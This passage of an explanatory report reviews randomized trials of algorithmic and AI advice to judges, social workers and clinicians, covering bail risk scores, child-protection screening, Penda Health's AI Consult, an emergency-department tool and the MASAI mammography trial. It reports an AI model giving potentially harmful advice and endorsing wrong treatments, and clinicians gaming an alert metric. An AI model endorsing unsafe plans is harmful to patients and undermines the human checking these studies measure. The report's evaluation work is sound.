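| Detained, new crime | Risky |

When a judge jails a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released. The decision that statisticians want to evaluate therefore also determines which outcomes they can observe, a difficulty they call the selective labels problem. It is serious for studies of human oversight because the ground truth is missing in exactly the cases where the judge was strict.

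Nobody can directly count the judge's unnecessary bails, meaning cash bail for people who would have come to court on a signature bond, but randomization makes it possible to compare their rates in the two groups. Because the groups were formed by chance, about the same share of people in each would have come to court on a signature bond. Some of these people got a signature bond and came to court, which the records show. The rest got cash bail unnecessarily. If the share who got a signature bond and came to court is lower in one group, the share who got unnecessary cash bail must be higher in that group by about the same amount.

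In the group without advice, 51.6% of people got a signature bond and came to all their court dates, compared with 51.1% in the group with advice. Unnecessary bail was therefore about half a percentage point more common with advice. The opposite mistake, a signature bond for someone who then missed court, is visible in the records and was 0.2 points more common with advice. In total, the judge's error rate was just under one point higher with advice. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points lower to 8 points higher, so the trial gives no sign of an improvement but could have missed a moderate one. The method gives only the difference between the groups, not the judge's total number of mistakes.

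Ben-Michael and colleagues refined this reasoning and also found that the advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Although a human decided every case in the trial, they were able to estimate upper and lower limits on how well the algorithm would have done alone. The algorithm would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well.

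Estimating the size of the three groups requires the stronger assumption that the records contain everything the judge used that also predicts behaviour. For missed court dates, Imai and colleagues estimate that 67% of cases were safe, 13% were preventable with some amount of bail, and 20% were risky. They found little overall effect of the advice on decisions in any group. The assumption is doubtful because the judge sometimes heard about jobs and family ties, which the data don't include, but the results changed little when the researchers allowed for moderate violations of it.

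### Why the advice did not change outcomes

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial. Making the advice available produced modest but statistically significant shifts toward its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the advice was available and 58% when it was not. New crime was about equally common overall, at 28% with advice and 27% without. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

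Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, and call both their best guess. One is that the scores did not separate people well, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail itself had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If the advice had made the official 13 percentage points more likely to choose the right decision for each of these people, misconduct would have fallen by 0.65 percentage points (5% of 13), which a trial of this size could not detect.

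This limits what any trial can show about oversight. If an official's decision hardly affects the outcome, good and bad overseers will get the same results. Researchers who look only at outcomes will then conclude that neither the advice nor the official's judgment makes a difference.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced the end of the Dane County trial in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, and wrote that the county would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report. The wider evidence is similar to Dane County's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, that judges often override it, and that there is little evidence on when overriding it helps.

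### The child protection trial

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) found a clearer benefit in a large Colorado county. When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers there decides whether to send an investigator. The teams send one for roughly 30% of reports and often have only minutes to decide.

The tool in this trial scored each child from 1 to 20 on the predicted chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. This chance was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The tool calculated the score mostly from the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

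The researchers randomly assigned each household, when it first came up during the trial, to have its children's scores either shown to the team or hidden. The household kept that assignment if it was reported again. If the researchers had randomized each report separately, nearly all families with many reports would have had their scores shown at some point, leaving little of the control group. The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children. According to their notes, the teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

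Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. These cover children whether or not the agency investigated, so, unlike in bail cases, the decision does not affect whether the outcome is observed. The effect an investigation would have had on a child who did not get one remains unknown. The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit that can point to maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm.

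Access to the tool lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.10. For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. Injury-related admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though the confidence interval just includes zero.

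This is moderate evidence of a benefit. The researchers named the six kinds of visit in advance but not the way of combining them. Other ways of combining them also pointed to less harm, though the statistical support was somewhat weaker in one case. Repeat reports and foster placements did not change detectably, but the trial was too small to show much about placements. An accidental check supports the main result. The score was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children in the advice group when the team tried to look it up, and these children fared about the same as the control group.

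### Did the social workers follow the scores?

With or without the tool, teams were about as likely to investigate children with high scores as children with low ones, and the overall number of investigations did not change. This rules out the obvious explanation, that teams with the tool investigated more of the children with high scores.

However, the teams chose different children to investigate when they had the tool. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool, which suggests that fewer children in danger went without a visit, though the interval for this difference just includes zero. Among those they did investigate, investigators found injuries about 5 percentage points more often with the tool, up from 6% without it.

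Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. Teams with the tool mentioned siblings or custody more often in their notes, and more often used words such as "prior" and "new" that distinguish the past from the present. The benefit was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from keywords in notes of uneven quality. The researchers cannot rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, simply reminded the teams to consider the family's history.

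### Whether departures from the advice are errors

A team may be right to leave a child with a score of 20 uninvestigated, because the score predicts how likely the child is to end up in foster care, while the team has to decide whether a visit now would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another one might have added little. Under the law, the team must also investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. It should not investigate a family, even one with a long history, if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

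Grimon and Mills tested whether the teams should have deferred to the score by calculating what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children investigated only by the teams would not have been harmed by missing the investigation, which favours the algorithm. For children who would have been investigated only under the rule, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation would have helped. Even so, the rule did slightly worse than the teams with the tool unless an investigation had an implausibly large benefit, although the difference could be due to chance.

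They also looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate. These children later suffered more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations when the teams did not have the tool and about 0.1 when they did. A rule requiring teams to investigate every child with a top score might have helped before they had the tool, but would have added little afterwards, because the teams had become better at choosing which of these children not to investigate.

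Following the algorithm in every case would probably not have improved decisions in either trial, and in Dane County it would have made them worse. An organisation that treats its override rate as an error rate would draw the wrong conclusion. These results are averages, and some individual overrides were surely mistakes. The comparison also depends on values, since Imai and colleagues calculate that the judge's decisions were better than the recommendations unless one considers a new crime or a missed court date much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. A software fault in another child welfare agency once produced advice that was known to be wrong, which allows a more direct test.

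### How advice in one case affects the next

In both trials the same officials decided cases with and without advice, so what they learned from the advice could carry over to cases without it. The Dane County judge saw the advice in about half of the cases, and the social workers alternated between households in the two groups. Keeping each household in one group prevents families from moving between conditions, but it doesn't prevent social workers from using what they remember from other households.

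*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a trial might measure. Each compares an official's results at the same point in time under two histories.

- The global effect compares having had advice in every case with never having had it. This is usually what an organisation wants to know before it adopts a tool.
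- The immediate effect compares getting advice for the first time with never having had it.
- The habituation effect compares having had advice in every case with getting it for the first time. Added to the immediate effect, it gives the global effect.
- The skilling effect compares losing the advice after having had it in every earlier case with never having had it. It is negative if people have lost skills and positive if they have learned.

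Estimating these effects separately can show what to fix. If the immediate effect is harmful but habituation is beneficial, officials may need training before they use the tool on real cases. If the immediate effect is beneficial but fades, officials may have started to accept the advice without thinking, or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews as well, because the estimates alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

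A hypothetical example shows how carry-over can shrink a measured effect. An official would decide 70% of cases correctly without ever seeing the tool and 80% correctly if they always used it, so the global effect is 10 percentage points. In a trial, the official instead gets the advice in a random half of cases. The official learns from it what to look for, and decides 74% of the cases without advice correctly. But the official gets only half as much practice with the tool, and decides 78% of the cases with advice correctly. The trial therefore measures an effect of only 4 percentage points.

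| Correct decisions | Never has advice | Has advice in half of cases | Always has advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cases without advice | 70% | 74% | – |
| In cases with advice | – | 78% | 80% |

The trial compares 78% with 74% and reports an effect of 4 points, which is 6 points too low. Better decisions in the control cases account for 4 of the missing points, and lack of practice accounts for the other 2. Adding more cases would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

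Carry-over can also make an effect look too large. Wang and Baiocchi work out the error for several simple models of behaviour. In one, officials agree with the algorithm more and more as they get used to it. After many cases, the error in a trial that randomizes each case approaches

−(1 − *p*) × (2*μ* − 1) × *β*,

where *p* is the share of cases with advice, *μ* is the share of recommendations that are right, and *β* is how much full habituation raises the chance that the official agrees. If the algorithm is right more often than not, growing agreement improves decisions, and the trial understates the benefit because its participants have had less exposure than they would in normal use. In another model, officials lose patience with the algorithm each time it is wrong. Less exposure then means less annoyance, and the trial makes a mostly accurate tool look better than it would prove in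 daily use.

Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over by checking whether the judge decided differently when more of the previous hearing day's cases had come with advice. They found no sign of this, but in their simulation the test had a good chance of detecting only large effects, those that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7 or more.

In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) raise the more basic objection that a judge may respond to how often advice has appeared over the whole trial. The share of cases with advice soon settles at about half, so comparing days cannot reveal its effect.

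Grimon and Mills found no evidence that having more cases with advice on a given day changed what happened to children in the control group, but the confidence intervals were wide. In interviews, social workers said they did not think they had changed how they handled control cases. If they did apply what they learned from the tool to those cases, the trial would probably understate the tool's benefit.

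### Choosing what to randomize

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. An AI tool found and read the papers, and one person checked its work. About a quarter of the trials took place in real working conditions. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the advice stopped. The table shows the main designs and how many trials used each. Most of the remaining trials compared people before and after they got the advice, without randomizing.

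| Design | What chance determines | Trials | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Which officials always have advice and which never do | 132 | Needs many officials, because they differ from one another |
| Crossover | Whether an official starts with or without advice, before switching | 66 | Those who start with advice carry what they learned into the period without it |
| Case-by-case | Which cases come with advice | 52 | Every official's control cases are open to carry-over |
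| Stepped wedge | When each official or office starts to get advice | 2 | Nobody loses the advice, so it cannot measure the skilling effect |

A parallel trial gives the cleanest estimate of the global effect, provided that officials do not influence one another. If colleagues discuss the tool, researchers may have to assign whole offices rather than individuals. The Dane County trial could not have used this design, because one judge made all the decisions that Imai and colleagues analysed. In the Colorado trial, about 170 social workers took part, but they worked in teams whose members changed from day to day, so a team would often have included people from both conditions.

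Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects. Some officials always have advice and some never do. A third group starts without advice and receives it at staggered times, and a fourth starts with advice and loses it at staggered times. On any date after the start, the trial therefore includes officials who have always had advice, never had it, recently gained it or recently lost it.

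The drawback of the double wedge is that each comparison uses only some of the officials. In simulations where officials came to agree with the algorithm more over time, the double wedge needed more than about 175 officials to estimate the global effect more accurately than a case-by-case trial when carry-over was strong, and more than 3,600 when it was weak. Few court systems could supply enough judges for this, and the median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers. For many studies, a slightly biased estimate from a case-by-case trial may therefore be closer to the truth than an unbiased but very noisy one.

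### How the share of flagged cases can change the result

Even a trial with a perfect control group tests an algorithm at one threshold. People choose how high a score must be before the tool recommends a stricter decision, and that choice determines how many cases it flags. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of the cases that Imai and colleagues analysed.

Raji and Liu suggest that officials can act on only so many warnings, and pay less attention to each one as warnings become more common. In a simple version of their model, the chance that a judge follows a recommendation he or she disagrees with is *b* − *a* × *s*, where *b* is the judge's initial willingness to do so, *s* is the share of all cases so far in which the judge has seen a high-risk flag, and *a* is how strongly seeing those flags reduces that willingness.

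Suppose that *b* is 0.6, *a* is 0.5, and the judge sees the advice in every case. The judge follows 50% of the recommendations he or she disagrees with if the tool flags 20% of cases, but only 30% if it flags 60%. If a case-by-case trial shows the advice in only half of the cases, the judge sees half as many flags, and the figures rise to 55% and 45%. The judge would follow a larger share of these recommendations in the trial than after the court adopted the tool for every case.

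Raji and Liu simulated this with the Dane County data, replacing the real judge with artificial ones who behaved according to the model. When they lowered the threshold so that the tool flagged more cases, the measured effect of the advice on decisions fell. The simulation cannot show that real judges tire in this way, because the researchers built that behaviour into it. To test that, a trial would have to randomize the tool's threshold across judges, as well as whether they see the advice.

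## Randomized trials of AI support in clinics

In the court and child protection trials, officials saw an algorithm's advice before they decided. With AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, clinicians write down their findings and plan first. An AI model then comments on them, and the clinician has to judge its criticism and decide whether to change anything. In 2025, two studies randomly assigned which of Penda's clinicians had the tool.

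Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and diagnose and prescribe on their own. Each time an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model far weaker than those of late 2026. A green mark means the model found no concerns. A yellow mark means it found a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red mark opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, but the officer doesn't have to change anything.

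### A control group with hidden alerts

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied Penda's introduction of the tool between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive it. Some left before the start, so 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. Together they handled nearly 40,000 patient visits.

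For the control group, the tool ran in shadow mode, storing its alerts without showing them. Hospitals often run a silent trial like this before staff see an AI's output. Penda ran its silent trial alongside live use, so the researchers could see which alerts the control clinicians would have received and how often they fixed the problem without an alert.

Penda's main measure was the left-in-red rate, the share of visits in which the AI's final response on any part of the record was red. If an officer changes the plan after a red alert, the model checks the record again and will probably return yellow or green, but if the officer changes nothing, the visit counts as left in red.

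At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert in both groups, even though the alerts were hidden from clinicians in the group without AI support. Without that comparison, the 60% or more of AI-group visits that ended without a red alert might have passed for decent compliance. The lack of difference was partly due to a technical failure. The tool had slowed down under heavy use, and red alerts did not always appear in time. Penda's engineers brought the average response time below three seconds.

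In March, Penda began actively promoting the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the officers, and managers sent each officer in the AI group their left-in-red rate and their decile rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group.

Officers with the tool also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the AI's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the control group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. The officers had apparently learned what would trigger an alert.

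Shadow mode raises an ethical problem because the tool can record warnings that nobody receives. One control patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the hidden tool had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination. An infant in the AI group also died after red alerts that recommended oxygen. The infant's death happened early in the rollout, and it is unclear whether the officer saw the alerts.

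### The tool or the coaching?

Korom and colleagues measured the quality of care by having 108 physicians rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The raters did not know which visits had involved the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The table shows how much less often errors occurred in the AI group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | February, before coaching | March and April, with coaching |
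|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% fewer (5% to 27%) | 32% fewer (22% to 41%) |
| Tests ordered | 14% fewer (3% to 24%) | 10% fewer (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer (6% more to 17% fewer) | 16% fewer (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% fewer (3% more to 11% fewer) | 13% fewer (7% to 18%) |

The researchers' main results are in the right-hand column. They measure the combined effect of the tool, the coaching and the ranking, since the control group got none of these. Korom and colleagues take the growth from February to March as evidence that coaching matters. That is plausible, but the intervals for the two periods overlap, and by then the officers had had more practice and Penda had made the tool faster.

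Penda could have separated the effects of the tool and the coaching by using four groups: tool and coaching, tool only, coaching only, and neither. With shadow mode, managers could have coached officers on alerts the officers had never seen. A weekly talk about these hidden alerts might have produced much of the benefit without any pop-ups.

Responding to the alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the control group, and the gap was widest in visits where the tool ran many times.

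### A target that officers can meet on paper

The left-in-red rate is useful for finding officers who ignore alerts, but it is risky as a target because the model reads only the notes. An officer can clear an alert about a missing examination by typing that the examination took place, even if it did not.

The physicians' ratings provide a partial check on the tool's colours. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits whose treatment plan was left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. The colours were therefore informative about treatment, as they were about diagnosis, but not about tests ordered, where the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. About a third of the red visits had no treatment error, so an officer who never leaves a visit in red is probably following some alerts that are wrong. By the end of the study, the tenth of officers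 with the lowest rates of leaving visits in red had reached zero.

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while the physicians found 13% fewer. The researchers mention a possible reason, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Officers who had spent weeks writing notes to satisfy one OpenAI model might well get better ratings from another. The physicians' ratings may be less affected by this problem, but they were also based only on the notes. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

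OpenAI funded the study, recruited the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several authors worked at OpenAI, and others worked for Penda, which had built the tool. Random assignment and blinded raters protect against some of the bias this could cause, but not against favourable choices of what to measure and emphasise.

### The trial with patient outcomes

The second study was more independent and set out to measure patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

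This cluster-randomized trial randomly assigns each officer's patients as a group rather than individually. The researchers chose this design to limit carry-over.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

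Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). In these raw figures, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI (odds ratio 1.08). After adjustment, they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. This matters because the trial, unlike the rollout, apparently did not balance the two groups within each clinic, and some clinics ended up almost entirely in one group.

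| Clinic | Patients in AI group | Patients in control group |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |

If treatment fails more often in the clinics where most patients saw an officer with AI, the AI group will look worse even if the tool helps everywhere. In the hypothetical example below, AI cuts failures by a quarter in both clinics.

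| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It probably explains Penda's result, but this is unproven because Agweyu and colleagues do not list the failures by clinic. Differences between individual officers could also contribute.

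The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares like with like, but it should be treated with some caution because the adjustment changes the direction of the result. Officers averaged fewer than two failures each, so the data contained little information about which officers had unusually high failure rates. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

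The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but is compatible with a modest one or none. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant. That figure obscures the fact that the AI group had more failures.

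### Better notes, similar outcomes

The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Agweyu and colleagues call this strong evidence of better care, but officers changed what they did less than what they wrote. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group, and the panel judged antibiotic use correct about equally often in both. The diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not improve detectably either. Some of these comparisons involve small numbers, so they do not rule out a real change in care. One sign of a change is that spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, more than the 4 cents the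 model cost. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The tool also let officers copy parts of its suggestions into their notes, so a physician who reads a well-argued plan cannot tell whether the officer reasoned better or pasted in the model's reasoning. The rollout may have had the same problem, since officers with the tool had longer notes. Researchers can avoid relying on notes by having a second clinician see the patient. Sautmann and Schwartz (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, did this in two Nigerian clinics. They compared health workers' plans, before and after AI feedback, with the judgment of physicians who had examined the same patients.

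Better decisions may hardly affect outcomes in primary care. Korom and colleagues report error reductions that imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits in the control group and about 49% in the AI group. Yet among the patients Penda reached by phone eight days later, only 4.3% in the control group and 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people with a cold recover whatever the officer prescribes. Similarly, in Dane County, the bail decision seemed to affect the behaviour of only a small share of defendants.

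Patients' own reports can even make worse care look better. In the rollout, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients who leave without the medicine they expected look for it elsewhere.

### How officers handled red alerts

The trial's most direct evidence on human oversight is a panel's review of 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the AI's advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest.

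Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' decision whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Ignored alerts alone cannot explain that last figure. There were only 427 full acceptances and complete rejections, so even if all of them were unjustified, at least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been cases where the officer followed part of the advice. That is half of all the cases where the officer did so. A record of only whether the officer accepted or rejected each alert would not show this.

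The panel's verdict may be too harsh, because it judged from the record while the officer had the patient in the room. One officer in the rollout complained that the tool kept returning red for injections, even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. But it seems unlikely that officers had good unwritten reasons in most of the 716 cases. Penda also offered no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial, whereas it had used coaching and ranking in the previous months.

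The review covered only red alerts, so it provides no evidence about dangerous plans that the AI had marked green. It also included only 42 pieces of unsafe advice, too few to estimate the catch rate precisely.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the tool's first version. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which an officer had asked the AI for comments. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them. Officers did not act on it in 48 cases, a catch rate of 42%, with an interval from 33% to 51%. In the other 67 cases (58%), some or all of the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. By contrast, officers used only about 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their original plan.

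Inertia could explain much of why officers followed bad advice more often than good advice. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases of bad advice again, they found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. Officers follow such advice by keeping their plan, whereas following good advice usually means changing it. In 62% of all visits, officers changed nothing in response to the AI. The endorsements are still a failure of the combined system, since neither the officer nor the AI corrected the original mistake.

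### When doctors stop opening the tool

The first version of AI Consult ran only when the officer clicked a button, while the second runs automatically. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), an emergency-department study published in *Nature Medicine* in August, suggests why this difference matters. It tested SHAKED, a tool that combines several language models. According to Yesil's summary, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026), the study followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units of a large hospital's emergency department, only one of which had the tool.

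Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but the doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Use also fell within each shift. Each additional hour at work lowered by 28% the odds that a doctor opened the tool (interval 17% to 38%).

If the odds of opening the tool are steadily multiplied by 0.72 each hour, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift (odds of 1.5) has a chance of about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

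Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but the later hours of a shift may also be busier or bring different work. The odds that doctors used the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have saved it for cases where they expected it to help. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. This is weak evidence about the tool's effect because each side had only one unit, so any other difference between the units could hide a benefit or falsely suggest one.

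A tool that doctors have to open can therefore lose influence even if nobody decides to reject its advice. The left-in-red rates before the coaching show that running the tool automatically solves only part of the problem.

### What the control officers already knew

The ideal control group for a trial of AI Consult would be officers who had never used it, but Penda had few of those by April 2025 because the first version had been available in all 16 clinics since February 2024. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits within eight months. At one clinic it had passed 80% by September.

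The rollout then gave the second version to half of the clinicians until 18 April 2025, and the trial began on 22 April. Both studies drew on the same workforce of just over 100 officers, so many officers in the trial's control group had almost certainly used some version of the tool, and some had probably been receiving coaching on it the week before. Agweyu and colleagues do not report how much each group had used the tool before the trial, or a break long enough for habits to fade.

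Control officers had used the tool until recently, so if they kept what they had learned from it, the trial would understate the tool's benefit compared with never having had it. The fall in first-response red alerts during the rollout suggests that officers did learn, though nobody has measured how long the learning lasts. The trial could also overstate the benefit, if some control officers had come to rely on the alerts and did worse without them.

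Officers in the two groups could also influence each other during the trial (contamination) because they worked in the same clinics. One clinician in the rollout had already noticed a "ripple effect on non users of AI" from colleagues' better notes. A faulty setting briefly gave some control officers the tool, which affected 45 visits. The researchers excluded 306 patients from the main analysis because they saw officers from both groups.

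Randomizing whole clinics would have prevented most of this contamination. But there were only 16 clinics, and their patients differed, so chance could easily have produced two very unequal groups. Assigning officers within each clinic, as in the rollout, keeps the groups balanced but doesn't prevent contamination. A larger network could randomize clinics in matched pairs.

### How many patients a trial would need

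The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The control group's failure rate was exactly the 2% they had assumed, although they later wrote that failures were less common than expected. Their unrealistic assumption was that a tool that comments on notes would halve the number of failures.

A standard formula shows how the required number of patients depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs about

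2 × 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients in total, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The trial's planners also multiplied their figure by 1.5, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and so provide less information than unrelated patients. They allowed for losing 10% of patients as well. The table applies both corrections.

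| Outcome | Rate without AI | Reduction to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2% | 50% | About 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 23% | About 43,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 13% | About 142,000 |
| Hospitalization or death | 0.37% | 23% | About 239,000 |

The difference between the two rates is squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. The trial's target of 9,000 patients was somewhat above the figure in the first row, but far below the number needed to confirm the 23% reduction it estimated.

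Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. NPR does not give the assumptions behind this number. By the formula above, that many people would be enough to detect a 13% reduction in treatment failures. The number may instead refer to hospitalizations and deaths. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial of those outcomes would need more than 100,000 patients, though their assumptions must differ from those in the table. The whole trial had only 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost.

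Whether a trial of that size would be worth running depends on the costs and risks of adopting the tool without one. At 4 cents per patient, preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would cost $8 in model fees per failure. A clinic might reasonably adopt the tool on weak evidence at that price, though officers' time and any coaching would cost more than the model. But rare harms are as hard to detect as rare benefits, and a trial with 33 serious events cannot rule them out.

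### A trial of 100,000 women

Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening was more than ten times larger. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software highlighted suspicious areas, and a risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read the scan. MASAI therefore tested whether clinics can safely reduce human checking and direct it to riskier cases.

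The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between screening rounds after a scan that seemed normal. These cancers include those that screening missed, so they provide some ground truth about cases that both the radiologists and the AI had passed. Researchers have to wait about two years for these results.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse than standard screening by more than a margin set in advance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces missed cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, and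 a simple calculation gives a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 1.2.

That interval is nearly as wide as the one from Kenya, even though MASAI had eleven times as many patients. The precision of such a comparison depends mainly on the number of events, and because the outcome was much rarer in MASAI, the two trials had similar numbers, with about 175 interval cancers in MASAI and 196 treatment failures in the Kenyan trial.

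MASAI could still support a practical decision because AI-supported screening had other benefits. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers, without more false positives. Given those gains, the trial only had to show that interval cancers had not become much more common. AI Consult saves officers no time, so its use has to be justified by better care, which requires a far larger trial to show.

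## Silent trials of clinical AI

In a silent trial, a hospital runs an AI before introducing it and hides the output from everyone. Penda's researchers hid the AI's alerts only from a control group, while other officers used the tool. Nobody oversees the AI during a silent trial, so the trial can't measure how often clinicians catch the AI's errors. But it can measure how often the AI errs on the hospital's own patients and how often clinicians err without it. Both are hard to measure once clinicians and the AI work together.

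### How a silent trial works

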